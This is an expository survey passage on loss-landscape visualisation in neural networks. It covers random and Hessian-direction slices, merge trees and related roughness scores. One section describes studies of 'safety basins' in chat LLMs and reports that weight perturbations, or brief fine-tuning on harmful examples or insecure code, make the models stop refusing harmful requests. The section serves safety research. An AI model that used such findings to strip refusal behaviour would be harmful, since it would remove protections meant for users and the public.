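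They also tried layer normalisation, which rescales each layer's part of the direction as a whole. In one comparison it made the solution with the worse test error look flatter, and they took this as a reason to prefer filter normalisation. If agreement with test error helped to select the normalisation, the same agreement in the resulting plots is weaker evidence that flat minima generalise better.

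### Depth, shortcuts and width

The best-known of these plots compare network architectures. Li and colleagues trained ResNets with 20, 56 and 110 layers on CIFAR-10, with and without shortcut connections. All runs lasted 300 epochs, with batches of 128 and a weight decay of 0.0005. The table gives the results in per cent. ResNet-56 without shortcuts appears twice because they trained it with two initial learning rates.

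| Network | Initial learning rate | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.1 | 0.29 | 7.37 |
| ResNet-20, no shortcuts | 0.1 | 0.56 | 8.18 |
| ResNet-56 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 5.89 |
| ResNet-56, no shortcuts | 0.1 | 6.49 | 13.31 |
| ResNet-56, no shortcuts | 0.01 | 0.70 | 10.83 |
| ResNet-110 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 5.79 |
| ResNet-110, no shortcuts | 0.01 | 8.73 | 16.44 |

With 20 layers, shortcuts made little visible difference, and the loss surface was a smooth bowl with nearly convex contours. Without shortcuts, the surface became rough at 56 layers, with large regions where the downhill direction did not point towards the solution. At 110 layers it was rougher still and rose steeply on every side. With shortcuts, the surface showed no such change, and the contour at a loss of 0.1 had almost the same width and shape at 20 layers as at 110.

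Giving ResNet-56 two, four or eight times as many filters per layer made the loss surface around its minima flatter, with no visible roughness. The extra width smoothed the surface even in versions without shortcut connections. Networks with wider contours had lower test error.

Li and colleagues checked whether the plots depended on which random directions were drawn. Ten random directions around a VGG-9 solution gave nearly identical curves. For ResNet-56 without shortcuts, plots over different random planes differed in detail, but all of them were rough. The contrast between rough and smooth surroundings therefore seems real for these solutions, though its causes and effects are harder to establish.

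Li and colleagues proposed that the shape of the loss surface explains which networks can be trained. A network that gives ten classes equal probability has a loss of ln 10, about 2.3, and common initialisations give a loss below 2.5. In the smooth plots the bowl rises to a loss of 4 or more, so a random initialisation would probably lie inside it. In the rough plots the bowl is shallower, and a random initialisation would probably lie in the rough region, where gradients carry little information. They add that SGD could not train a 156-layer network without shortcuts.

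This is plausible, but the plots do not establish it. The plane is centred on the end of training and does not contain the starting point. Two points with the same loss can be far apart and have very different surroundings. Shortcuts also change how gradients pass through the layers, which could make training easier and the surroundings of the final point smoother without one causing the other. Later work on spurious minima includes theorems about shortcuts.

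The claim about generalisation has a similar weakness. ResNet-110 has a test error 10.7 points lower than the version without shortcuts, but 8.7 of those points also appear in the training error, so the network without shortcuts mostly failed to fit the data. At 56 layers, with the lower learning rate, the network without shortcuts fit the data fairly well, and most of its disadvantage was on new images. A rough surface with high test error can therefore reflect either poor fitting or poor generalisation. The two runs of ResNet-56 without shortcuts have the same architecture and training data but end with test errors of 10.83% and 13.31%. The point where training stops matters as well as the overall shape of the loss, and a plot of the loss around that point depends on both.

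A plane can also look convex when the full surface is not, because the curvature it shows is an average over many directions. Li and colleagues therefore checked the Hessian directly.

### Where the method fails

Batch normalisation causes a further problem because it uses the current batch's statistics during training ("train mode") but stored running averages afterwards ("eval mode"). Perturbing the weights changes the inputs to batch normalisation layers, so the stored averages no longer match them. Gabdullin (2024), in *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes*, found that the outputs of some layers then grow uncontrollably, raising the loss so much that the plot shows one enormous spike and no readable detail.

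Gabdullin tested six kinds of image classifier with several normalisations. For ResNets, the loss exploded in eval mode but not in train mode. For LeNet, AlexNet and SqueezeNet, three older convolutional networks, it exploded in both modes when he used random directions. It never exploded for MobileNet or a vision transformer. Filter normalisation did not prevent the problem in the networks prone to it, though measuring a filter's length by the sum of absolute values sometimes helped, as did replacing the random directions with the two directions of greatest curvature.

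The range of the plot explains part of this. Gabdullin let α run from −20 to 20, whereas the VGG-9 curves of Li and colleagues run from −1 to 1. At α = 20, each perturbed filter is about twenty times as long as the original. If every layer's output grows in proportion, five layers without working normalisation would multiply the signal by about three million. Filter normalisation limits the change in each filter, but the effects still multiply from layer to layer. Plots in train mode avoid this for ResNets, but they describe a network that, unlike the deployed one, recomputes its averages at every point on the grid.

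Bain's experiments contradict the link between flatness and low test error. He trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on Fashion-MNIST with Adam, using batch sizes from 2 to 16,000, and plotted the loss over filter-normalised planes. The surface around the trained weights was flat and shallow for small batches, grew sharper and deeper as the batches grew, and became flat and shallow again at the largest sizes. Test performance was best at batch sizes between 160 and 1,600, where the surface was not at its flattest.

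Bain's other experiment removed weights from a LeNet-5 trained on CIFAR-10. A "winning ticket" is a sparse subnetwork that trains about as well as the full network, found by repeatedly training, deleting the smallest weights and resetting the rest to their initial values. Bain compared such tickets with random subnetworks of the same size. With about 3% of the weights left, the random subnetworks were 16 percentage points less accurate on test images, and the loss surface around them was much flatter.

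Flatness here seems to mean that the network had learned little. If the loss is already high at the centre, a perturbation can't make performance much worse. Bain still found that convex-looking surroundings went with good training when the minimum was deep enough. This suggests comparing sharpness only between solutions that fit their data about equally well, and the deep networks in the shortcut experiment did not.

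Some later studies drop the normalisation. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 93 million and 170 million parameters and plotted the loss along one fixed Gaussian direction at many points in training. The curve widened early in training, and later it was wider for batches of 0.49 million tokens than for batches of 7.8 million. They cite Li and colleagues as evidence that random directions capture sharpness reliably, but Li and colleagues made that case only for filter-normalised directions and warned that unnormalised ones cannot be used to compare two solutions.

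The comparison also varies batch size while using weight decay, the combination that reversed the VGG-9 plots. Zhou and colleagues have other evidence for the early widening, because the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian fell over the same period. Those eigenvalues also depend on the scale of the weights. This does not undermine the stability limit that Zhou and colleagues derive from the curvature, because the limit concerns the steps the optimiser takes in the actual coordinates. The plots are weaker evidence that smaller batches found a better kind of solution.

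### Basins in language models

Most plots of loss landscapes describe image classifiers. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard note in their review that the vast majority of empirical studies used MNIST, CIFAR-10 or both. For large language models, the vertical axis often shows a score on some task, so the plot shows how far one can move the weights before the model fails at that task.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, applied this to LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Mistral and Vicuna, four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They moved each model's weights along random directions, normalised layer by layer, and tested it at 20 steps per axis on 80 harmful requests. They measured the attack success rate, the share of requests that the model did not refuse. Close to the original weights, the models refused almost as often as before. Beyond a certain distance they suddenly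 stopped refusing, and Peng and colleagues named the flat region a "safety basin". General capability instead peaked at the original weights and declined gradually.

A keyword search decided whether an answer was a refusal, which is a crude test. In one comparison, a base model (one without safety training) seemed safer than it was because it repeated instructions that contained refusal words. The test would also count a broken model that writes nonsense as unsafe. Peng and colleagues say that the models still wrote fluently where the attack success rate was high, which makes it less likely that nonsense output explains the high rates.

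Peng and colleagues summarised the plot in a score called VISAGE, the average safety margin over perturbations of up to half a layer's norm in either direction. They tried eight directions and used the average of three, which was already close to the average of all eight. Before perturbation, the four models had similar attack success rates on 520 harmful requests, from 0.19% to 2.5%, but their scores differed, with LLaMA3 highest and Vicuna lowest. They use the score to predict how much safety a model keeps after fine-tuning (further training on a small new data set).

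Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, extended the idea to other abilities, testing general knowledge, school mathematics, programming and the refusal of harmful requests on versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Their random directions are Gaussian noise without filter normalisation. For Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score did not change until the noise reached 0.001 per weight. The mathematics score stayed at 0.84 and the general knowledge score at 0.76 up to noise of 0.0015.

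The programming score is stable at first and then slopes down over a long stretch, so it is less like a flat floor with a cliff around it. It started at 0.88, was 0.86 at 0.0015, 0.80 at 0.003 and 0.45 at 0.005, and reached zero at 0.006. Chen and colleagues' plots rescale each curve to run from 0 to 1, which makes different abilities comparable but hides how well the model did to begin with.

Bigger models had wider basins. The Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters had no clear basin, and the 32-billion model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion model's. Since the directions are not normalised, differences in the typical size of the weights could account for part of this.

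The choice of measure matters even more. When Chen and colleagues replaced task success with the likelihood the model assigns to the right text, the basin disappeared and the curve became smooth. They use this to explain why Peng and colleagues saw capability fall gradually. A model that always writes its highest-scoring next word gives the same answer until another word scores higher, so the loss can rise steadily while the success rate stays the same. Wang and colleagues' error plateaus on the line from initialisation behaved in much the same way. Chen and colleagues think this threshold is only part of the explanation, because the wording of the model's answers often changed inside the basin while the final answer stayed correct. Either way, a basin in task success does not imply a flat region of the training loss.

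They then compared random directions with others of the same length. To find the worst case they searched for the direction that raised the failure rate most. Even the smallest step they plotted along it destroyed every ability they tested. Directions from fine-tuning fell in between:

- The direction towards an official version of Qwen2.5-7B, trained on data like the original, gave a safety basin much like the random one.
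- The direction from one epoch on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with answers, gave a narrower and sharper basin.
- Ten steps on harmful examples gave a direction along which safety collapsed quickly while mathematics, programming and general knowledge survived.

They found a similar split with a data set of programs that contain deliberate security holes. The safety basin was much narrower along the training gradient of that data set than along the gradient from secure programs, while the basins for general knowledge were about equally wide.

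### From a few random directions to most directions

Chen and colleagues plotted a single random direction for each landscape. To say something about most directions, they treat each random direction as a trial, which succeeds if moving along it by a given noise scale leaves the score exactly as it was at the centre. For a fixed model, task and noise scale, every trial has the same unknown probability p of success, where p is the share of all directions that leave the score unchanged.

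The Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard result about repeated coin tosses, turns the number of successes into a lower limit on p. For 99% confidence, the limit is the value of p that gives a 0.5% chance of at least that many successes. If all n draws succeed, the limit is 0.005^(1/n), so ten successes out of ten show that at least 59% of directions keep the score, and about fifty out of fifty raise that to 90%. The formula does not depend on the number of parameters, so a few dozen samples bound p as tightly in a space of 7 billion dimensions as in one with seven.

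Using 100,000 samples at each noise scale, Chen and colleagues conclude that more than 90% of directions leave the safety of Qwen2.5-7B unchanged at a scale of 0.01, and more than 65% at 0.02. These scales are inconsistent with their other figures. The safety score stayed constant only up to 0.001 along the direction they plotted, and elsewhere they give the size of the basin as 0.003. The logic of the bound is sound, but the estimated width of the basin could be off by a factor of ten.

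"Most directions" differ even more from the directions that matter in training. Noise of 0.003 on each of 7 billion weights moves the model a total distance of about 251, but only about 0.003 along any one direction chosen in advance, because the motion spreads over all the dimensions. Chen and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moves the weights along its own direction. One run on Alpaca moved them by 3.14, about a thousand times as far as the noise does in that direction. A run on harmful examples with a very small learning rate moved them by 0.071, more than twenty times as far.

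A random sample could therefore show that 99.999% of directions are safe and still contain none of the directions that gradient descent finds. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. A pretrained model is not at a minimum, so some directions must lower its loss, yet the random plots show none. They explain that such directions are so rare that a Gaussian vector is almost perpendicular to all of them.

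Chen and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B lies about 26 from the base model that preceded its instruction training, a tenth of the basin's radius of 251. They left base models out of the study because those models cannot hold a conversation and so could not take the tests. A point well within the radius therefore lacks the abilities that the basin is supposed to preserve. The radius describes how far one can go in a typical direction, but it does not guarantee that every model within that distance works.

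They offer a guarantee that covers every direction, but it is weak. It applies to a "smoothed" model, whose score is the average over copies with Gaussian noise of scale σ added to the weights. Moving the weights by a distance r can change this average by at most r/(√(2π)·σ). With σ = 0.003 the limit is about 133r, and since the score lies between 0 and 1, the bound is uninformative beyond r ≈ 0.0075. A sharper version of the theorem extends the guaranteed region to about 0.01, which is less than every fine-tuning distance they measured.

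A training experiment gives better evidence that the width of the basin matters than the plots of image classifiers do, because it intervened on the width. Chen and colleagues pretrained a GPT-2 model with 127 million parameters while adding noise to its weights at each step, which widened its basin, and compared it with a model trained in the ordinary way. After pretraining, the model trained with noise had a slightly higher loss on the original text, 2.97 against 2.94. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, its loss on that text was lower, 3.37 against 3.49, so it had forgotten less. However, noise during training may change more about a network than the width of its basin.

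### Random steps that improve a model

Gan and Isola (2026) found in *Neural Thickets* that random perturbation can improve a model, whereas the basin picture treats it as harmless at best. They added Gaussian noise of 0.005 per weight to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, a thousand times each, and measured accuracy on reasoning tasks. Small models sat on a local peak of accuracy, where nearly every perturbation hurt, while large models sat in a dip, with better versions in many directions. The share of perturbations that improved a task grew with model size.

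The perturbations that helped most with one task tended to hurt others. Gan and Isola conclude that the pretraining loss can look flat despite this structure, because it averages over many tasks whose losses rise and fall in different places. A plot of the total loss over a plane would not show the structure. Their result also seems to conflict with that of Chen and colleagues, who found that Qwen2.5-7B's programming score fell by half at the same noise scale. However, the tasks were different, and one random direction could have missed improvements that a thousand would catch.

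Gan and Isola built a training method on the finding. It draws up to 5,000 perturbations, keeps the 50 that perform best on a small set of examples, and combines their answers by vote. The method raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the school-mathematics benchmark GSM8K from 79.8% to about 87%. In an analysis of where such gains came from, 12.3% of the test questions were ones that the original model had got wrong, and another 19.0% were ones that it had answered correctly but in a format that the checker rejected.

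Picking the best of many noisy candidates also makes them look better than they are. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tests 300 perturbations at several noise scales. The 20 that scored highest on a selection set of GSM8K questions were then retested on new questions. In 12 of 18 models, some of the 20 still beat the original model, but on average only a fifth did.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains from perturbing a model's weights, then achieved them with the weights frozen. They added a fixed random number to the score of each word in the model's vocabulary, kept the versions that did best on a few examples, and combined their answers by vote. On 500 mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for perturbing all the weights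 with the same number of candidates and votes. On reasoning tasks across four model sizes, the frozen-weight method was more accurate in 13 of 15 comparisons and within 0.6 points in the other two.

Dufour and colleagues also show mathematically that a small change to the weights acts mainly by shifting the output scores. Much of the improvement that Gan and Isola credited to the neighbourhood of the weights then comes from selection and voting. Dufour and colleagues allow that there may still be better models nearby, but the gains from voting among random perturbations do not show that there are.

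## What a slice hides, and methods that show more

A plot over a line or a plane shows only a slice of the loss. A short calculation shows that a random slice through a saddle usually looks like a slice through a minimum.

### The curvature along a random line

A random one-dimensional slice through a critical point θ* plots the loss at θ* + αz, where the entries of z are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The gradient at θ* is zero, so for small α the loss changes by about ½α²·zᵀHz, where H is the Hessian at θ*. The plotted curve therefore has curvature zᵀHz at θ*.

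The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular to each other, so they can serve as a new set of axes. A Gaussian vector of this kind has the same distribution after any rotation, so its components z₁, z₂, … along the new axes are also independent draws with mean 0 and variance 1. Along each new axis H simply multiplies by the eigenvalue λᵢ, which gives

zᵀHz = Σ λᵢzᵢ².

Each zᵢ² has mean 1 and variance 2, so the curvature along a random line has mean Σ λᵢ, which is the trace of the Hessian, and variance 2Σ λᵢ².

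Suppose a loss has 1,000 parameters and, at some critical point, 600 eigenvalues of +1 and 400 of −1. The mean curvature along a random line is 600 − 400 = 200. The variance is 2 × 1,000 = 2,000, so the standard deviation is about 45. A line shows negative curvature only if the curvature falls about 4.5 standard deviations below its mean, which happens about 4 times in a million. Almost every random line would show a minimum, although the point is a saddle with 400 perpendicular directions of descent.

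Filter normalisation does not remove the problem. It rescales the entries of z, so the mean becomes a weighted trace, but the plot still shows only the sum of the curvatures in all directions.

### Saddles on random planes

A plane gives a plot more chances to catch a falling direction, because it contains many lines. Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing High-Dimensional Loss Landscapes with Hessian Directions*, worked out how much this helps. For a plane spanned by two random directions η and δ, let A = ηᵀHη, C = δᵀHδ and B = ηᵀHδ. The largest and smallest curvatures on the plot are then

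½(A + C ± √((A − C)² + 4B²)).

The plot shows a saddle when one of these is positive and the other negative. On average, A and C equal the trace and B is zero. The average plane is therefore a round bowl if the trace is positive, a dome if negative and flat if zero, but never a saddle.

A random two-dimensional slice can hide a saddle. In one test, a function with 1,801 parameters had a saddle where the loss rises along 1,000 of the axes and falls along 800. Only about 0.5% of 10,000 random planes through that point showed a saddle. When the function had equal numbers of rising and falling axes, about a quarter of the planes still hid it. In that case, averaging the 2 × 2 Hessians of many planes gives a flat surface, while averaging the larger and smaller curvatures separately across planes shows the saddle.

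Böttcher and Wheeler therefore advise against reading flatness in a random plot as a sign that a network will generalise, since large curvatures of opposite sign can cancel. They also dispute Li and colleagues' statement that the curvatures on a random plot are weighted averages of the curvatures of the full surface, arguing instead that they are functions of weighted sums of the Hessian's entries. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because each extreme curvature on the plot is the curvature along some direction in the plane, which is a sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues with non-negative weights. It is a mistake, though, to treat those weights as plain random draws, because the extreme directions depend on the Hessian.

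Random slices do measure the trace of the Hessian well. Böttcher and Wheeler fitted a parabola to the loss along each of many random lines and averaged the curvatures. The average converged to the trace about as fast as Hutchinson's method, the standard estimator, which needs products of the Hessian with random vectors.

### Plotting along the Hessian's own directions

Böttcher and Wheeler make saddles visible by replacing the random directions with two eigenvectors of the Hessian H, those with the most positive and the most negative eigenvalues. The Hessian of a network with 855,770 parameters has over 700 billion entries, so they never store it. Instead, they compute the product of H with a vector v as the gradient of ∇L·v, which takes two backward passes. An iterative method uses these products to find the eigenvalue λ₁ of largest magnitude. They then run the same method on H − λ₁I and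 add λ₁ back to the result. If λ₁ is positive, this shift makes the most negative eigenvalue of H the largest in magnitude, so the second run finds it.

They applied the method to two CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with SGD, a ResNet-56 and a DenseNet-121. Each layer in a DenseNet receives the outputs of many earlier layers.

| Network | Parameters | Most positive eigenvalue | Most negative eigenvalue |
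|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | 855,770 | 5,007.9 | −16.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 6,956,298 | 1,937.5 | −109.1 |

On filter-normalised random planes, ResNet-56 and DenseNet-121 both seemed to sit at a minimum, but on planes of Hessian directions both sat at a saddle. For DenseNet-121, the lowest training loss on the Hessian plane was less than a tenth of the loss at the trained weights, and it lay about 0.2 away from them along the direction of negative curvature. The test loss at that point was high, however, so moving there would fit the training data better without giving a better classifier. For ResNet-56, the possible reduction in training loss was small. SGD rarely stops exactly where the gradient is zero, so some of the drop may come from a remaining slope rather than from negative curvature.

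Li and colleagues had checked their own plots differently, by computing the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the full Hessian at every point of a plotted plane and mapping the ratio |λ_min/λ_max|. The ratio was close to zero where the plot looked convex and large where it looked rough. For a DenseNet, it stayed below 1% over a large region.

Eigenvalues reflect the curvature in every direction, so this check would expose the saddle with 600 rising and 400 falling directions, where the ratio is 1. It is good evidence that the smooth plots were not hiding downward curvature comparable to the upward curvature. It does not establish that the centre is a minimum, because a large λ_max can make the ratio small on its own. For Böttcher and Wheeler's ResNet-56 the ratio is 0.3%, yet moving 0.05 along the direction of most negative curvature should lower the loss by about ½ × 16.4 × 0.05² ≈ 0.02,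 which matters when the training loss is already small. Their DenseNet-121 has a ratio of 5.6%. The ratio also does not show how many eigenvalues are negative, and the map covers only points on the plane.

### What a slice can prove

A convex function is convex along every line and on every plane, so a single slice with a hump proves that the whole loss is not convex. But a convex slice does not prove that the whole loss is convex, as the example with 400 descent directions shows.

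If two points on a slice are joined by a path that stays on the slice and never rises above height c, the same path exists in the full parameter space, so the points lie in the same valley. If a ridge separates them on the slice, a path outside the slice may still go around it, like the curved paths between independently trained networks. The barrier on a slice is therefore an upper limit on the barrier in the full space, and a spurious valley on a slice may not be a valley of the full loss.

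Hessian-direction plots are slices too, so the same limits apply to them. In *Visualizing, Rethinking, and Mining the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), deliberately chosen directions, such as the negative gradient, gave much more complicated curves than most published slices, which are nearly smooth. Combining these directions produced saddles and a surface shaped like the gutter around the bottom of a bottle.

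### Almost any picture is in there somewhere

Skorokhodov and Burtsev (2019), in *Loss Landscape Sightseeing with Multi-Point Optimization*, searched for planes on which the loss forms a picture they had picked in advance. They reduced a black-and-white picture to about 50 × 50 pixels and matched each pixel to a point on a plane in weight space, so each pixel stands for one network. Three weight vectors define the plane, one for a corner and two for perpendicular directions of equal length. Gradient descent then adjusts these vectors to make the loss low at black pixels and high at white ones. They capped the loss at white pixels at 2.5, because otherwise a plane with very large loss everywhere would have scored well.

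They used small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found every picture of adequate size that they tried in the loss surface. On Fashion-MNIST, the picture was almost the same whether they computed the loss on training or test images. Random patterns of 30 × 30 pixels were much harder to fit for networks with batch normalisation than for networks without it. They took this as a sign that batch normalisation smooths the loss, although the experiment directly measures only how easily their search finds such patterns.

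Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Neural Network's Loss Surface Contains Every Low-dimensional Pattern*, proved the claim in their title for any large enough deep network and any data set. Their construction sets the first layer's input weights to zero, so the network's output doesn't depend on its input. The biases of two first-layer neurons are the coordinates h = (h₁, h₂) of a plane, and the later layers turn h into an output p(h), the same for every example. With squared error, a constant output p gives a loss of (p − ȳ)² + Var(y), where ȳ is the average label and Var(y) is the variance of the labels. If the later layers compute p(h) = ȳ + √T(h), the loss on the plane is the pattern T(h) plus a constant. This works if the later layers form a universal approximator, meaning that with enough neurons they can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired.

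This version of the construction fails with one hidden layer, because only a weighted sum follows the first layer. Czarnecki and colleagues remark that combinations of units would also work, and a tilted plane does extend the argument to wide one-hidden-layer networks with biases. Each coordinate of the position h on this plane shifts the biases of all the neurons, so neuron j has the bias aⱼ·h + cⱼ. With the input weights at zero, the output is Σ uⱼρ(aⱼ·h + cⱼ). This is itself a one-hidden-layer network with input h, so with enough neurons it can approximate any continuous function of h. The loss of a wide one-hidden-layer network therefore also contains every such picture.

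The construction also explains why the pictures look the same on test data. The outputs of the networks on the plane do not depend on the inputs, so each network's loss depends only on how often each label occurs. A balanced data set with ten classes gives the same picture whether it contains digits or clothes. Finding the plane is an ordinary supervised learning problem with changed targets, so it is no harder than training.

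Networks that ignore their input are not useful, but a second theorem shows that the pictures can also appear near good solutions. If the remaining first-layer neurons keep random input weights, the later layers still receive information about each example. A sufficiently deep network can then approximate the output yᵢ + √T(h) on example i to any desired accuracy. Producing that output exactly would give a loss of T(h) at every point of the plane and fit all the data where T is zero.

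The existence of a plane with a striking shape is therefore not evidence about a network. A slice is informative only if the rule for choosing it was fixed before anyone looked at the picture, as with random directions, Hessian eigenvectors or the line between two trained networks. Czarnecki and colleagues also warn against training methods that reward a pleasant shape on a low-dimensional slice, since a network could produce that shape without changing how it processes its inputs.

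### Building a merge tree by hand

People can see the shape of a surface over a plane, but not over three or more dimensions. A merge tree works in any number of dimensions and records the low regions, how deep they are and where they join. Suppose the loss at 15 points of a grid is as follows, and two points are neighbours if they are side by side or one above the other.

| | a | b | c | d | e |
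|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 5 | 10 | 13 | 9 | 3 |
| Middle | 1 | 6 | 12 | 7 | 8 |
| Bottom | 4 | 11 | 14 | 2 | 15 |

As water floods the grid from below, three separate lakes appear at heights 1, 2 and 3, because none of these points touches another. The points 4, 5 and 6 join the first lake, and 7 joins the lake that began at 2. The point with loss 8 touches both the 7 and the 3, so the two lakes on the right merge at that height. The points 9, 10 and 11 only enlarge existing lakes. The point with loss 12 lies between the 6 and the 7, so it joins the left lake to the right one, leaving a single lake.

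The merge tree has a leaf for each minimum (1, 2 and 3) and a branching point for each merger. These branching points are the grid's saddles. The branches from 2 and 3 meet at 8, and the combined branch meets the one from 1 at 12. The lake around 3 is a spurious valley from height 3 until it merges with the lake around 2 at height 8. The merged lake is also a spurious valley until height 12.

Persistence measures how long a lake lasts on its own. When two lakes merge, by convention the one with the higher minimum ends. The lake that began at 3 ends at 8, so its persistence is 5, and the lake that began at 2 ends at 12, so its persistence is 10. The lake that began at 1 never ends. A persistence barcode draws a bar for each lake from its start to its end, and a persistence diagram plots the two heights as a point. Both contain less than the tree because they omit which lake merged into which.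 Small persistence usually means a shallow dip or noise.

Several groups compute scores from these objects. For two-dimensional loss surfaces, *Evaluating Loss Landscapes from a Topology Perspective* (2024) counts the minima and saddles in the merge tree and averages the persistence over all pairs. These scores describe only the sampled points, so they miss any ridge between neighbouring grid points. Low-loss regions that are separate on the grid may also join outside the slice.

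### Profiles over three and four directions

In *Visualizing Loss Functions as Topological Landscape Profiles*, Geniesse, Chen and colleagues (2024) use merge trees to draw slices with more than two dimensions. They compute the top n eigenvectors of the Hessian, evaluate the loss at 41 positions along each, and link each point to its nearest neighbours. They then draw the merge tree of these points as a flat picture in which each branch becomes a basin. The basin's height shows the loss, and its width shows the number of sampled points on the branch.

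They tested the profiles on networks trained to solve a convection equation, which describes something carried along at a constant speed. The networks fail as the speed increases, although the equation does not get much harder. The profile looked like a funnel where the error was low and like a wide bowl with more saddle points where it was high. Five runs with different random seeds gave similar profiles at low and high speeds and varied most at intermediate speeds, where some runs succeeded and others failed. The bowls, like the surroundings of Bain's random subnetworks, are flat because the loss is already high.

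They also tracked a UNet, an image-segmentation network, through 30 epochs of training on pet photographs, this time over two directions. The basin was shallow at a high loss at first, then grew deep and steep-sided, and later flattened at a low loss. Learning rates that were too small or too large gave deeper basins. Across both tests, better models had simpler profiles, but this is only an association, as no one changed the profile to see whether performance would change too.

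A profile over four directions had many more critical points than one over three, but about the same overall shape. With 41 positions per direction, each added direction multiplies the number of loss evaluations by 41, from 68,921 for three directions to about 2.8 million for four.

### Landscaper and the SMAD score

Chen, Hadler and colleagues (2026), in *Landscaper*, built these steps into a software package that normally uses two to five Hessian directions. It also computes a score for roughness, the saddle–minimum average distance (SMAD):

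SMAD = (1/|S|) Σ (pᵢ/R)·(wᵢ/N).

The sum runs over the |S| minima. For minimum i, pᵢ is the height from it to the saddle where its branch ends, and wᵢ is the number of points on the branch. R is the range of the loss over all N sampled points. In the grid above, the branch from 1 rises 11 to its saddle and has 6 points, the branch from 2 rises 6 and has 2, and the branch from 3 rises 5 and has 1. With R = 14 and N = 15, the score is (66 + 12 + 5)/(3 × 14 × 15) ≈ 0.13.

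A low score does not guarantee a smooth landscape, although Chen, Hadler and colleagues read it that way. A tiny extra dip adds a term close to zero and raises the number of minima by one, so it lowers the average. A surface with the same three lakes and many small dips would be rougher than the grid but have a lower score.

They tested the score on several kinds of network, with mixed results:

- For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, shortcut connections lowered the average score from 0.0057 to 0.00015. Without shortcuts, the standard deviation across random seeds was 0.0098, larger than the average itself, so a few rough runs may account for most of the gap.
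- Three convolutional networks scored 0.234 when undertrained, 0.130 when well trained and 0.294 when overfitted. They also differed in the amount of training data and regularisation, so the score was not the only thing that varied.
- For two networks that predict properties of molecules, the score did not correlate significantly with the difference in their accuracy, while the trace of the Hessian did. Half of the 20 trained networks had a negative trace, so a random slice through them would curve downwards on average.
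- In one run of a BERT language model, between training steps 20,000 and 40,000, the score fell from 0.107 to 0.065 while the trace rose from 534 to 5,413. They conclude that the model entered a basin that was steeper but simpler in shape. Each surface had only 11 × 11 points.

The most ambitious test used networks that predict the outcome of catalysed chemical reactions. Chen, Hadler and colleagues trained the networks on published results, some with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples, and others with extra chemical features. They computed the score from the loss on held-out published results, then tested whether it predicted the error on a separate set of new experiments.

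| Version | Error, published data | Error, new experiments | SMAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.00068 |
| 10-fold augmentation | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.00017 |
| 20-fold augmentation | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.0022 |
| 100-fold augmentation | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.00072 |
| Charge features | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.00020 |
| xTB features | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.00047 |

The rank correlation between the score and the error on new experiments is 0.93. The ordinary error on published data does nearly as well, at 0.90 across the same six versions. Chen, Hadler and colleagues predicted each version from the other five, and found that adding the logarithm of the score to a prediction based on the ordinary error cut the prediction error from 0.135 to 0.020. But six versions are very few on which to fit and test a formula with two predictors.

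In the same chemistry networks, basins that looked separate over three Hessian directions turned out to be parts of one valley over five. The extra directions changed little when one eigenvalue was much larger than the rest. By the rule for slices, a connection in five dimensions also exists in the full space, and the barrier in three dimensions was only a feature of the slice. But grids in five dimensions are necessarily coarse, so they can miss a ridge and show a connection that does not exist.

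Choosing directions by the size of their eigenvalues also favours those in which the loss curves upward most sharply. In Böttcher and Wheeler's ResNet-56, the most negative eigenvalue was about 300 times smaller in magnitude than the largest, so the loss would probably rise along all five directions chosen by size. This method would then also miss the descent directions that random planes miss.

Computing time is the other limit. On one high-end GPU, Landscaper took 73 seconds to compute a surface over two directions and 927 seconds to compute one over three. Chen, Hadler and colleagues say that the score works best alongside other measures and needs testing on larger models.

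### Maps of several training runs

All these methods examine the neighbourhood of one trained network. *LossLens* (2024) compares several by drawing each as a node in a graph and placing networks close together if their internal activity on the same inputs is similar, as measured by centred kernel alignment. The layout is not a map of the loss, because distance in the graph represents similarity of behaviour rather than distance between weights. *LossLens* also shows the local loss surface and curvature around each network.

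In *GlobScope*, Mustaq and Tricoche (2026) train an autoencoder on the weights of several training runs, collected at different stages. The autoencoder compresses all the weights of a network to two numbers, which become that network's position on a map, and then reconstructs the weights from them. The reconstructing half can turn any position on the map, including those between the runs, into a full set of weights. Mustaq and Tricoche compute the loss of the resulting network at each position and summarise the surface with a merge tree, after removing dips with a persistence below 0.1.

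They tested it on a fully connected network for MNIST, a ResNet-56 for CIFAR-10 and four-block convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The reconstruction error was 0.000007, compared with 0.004 for kernel PCA and 0.5 for UMAP, two common methods for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. They also drew the curved low-loss paths that Garipov and colleagues' method finds between solutions, and the effect of reordering neurons to align two networks. They report that the map agrees with both.

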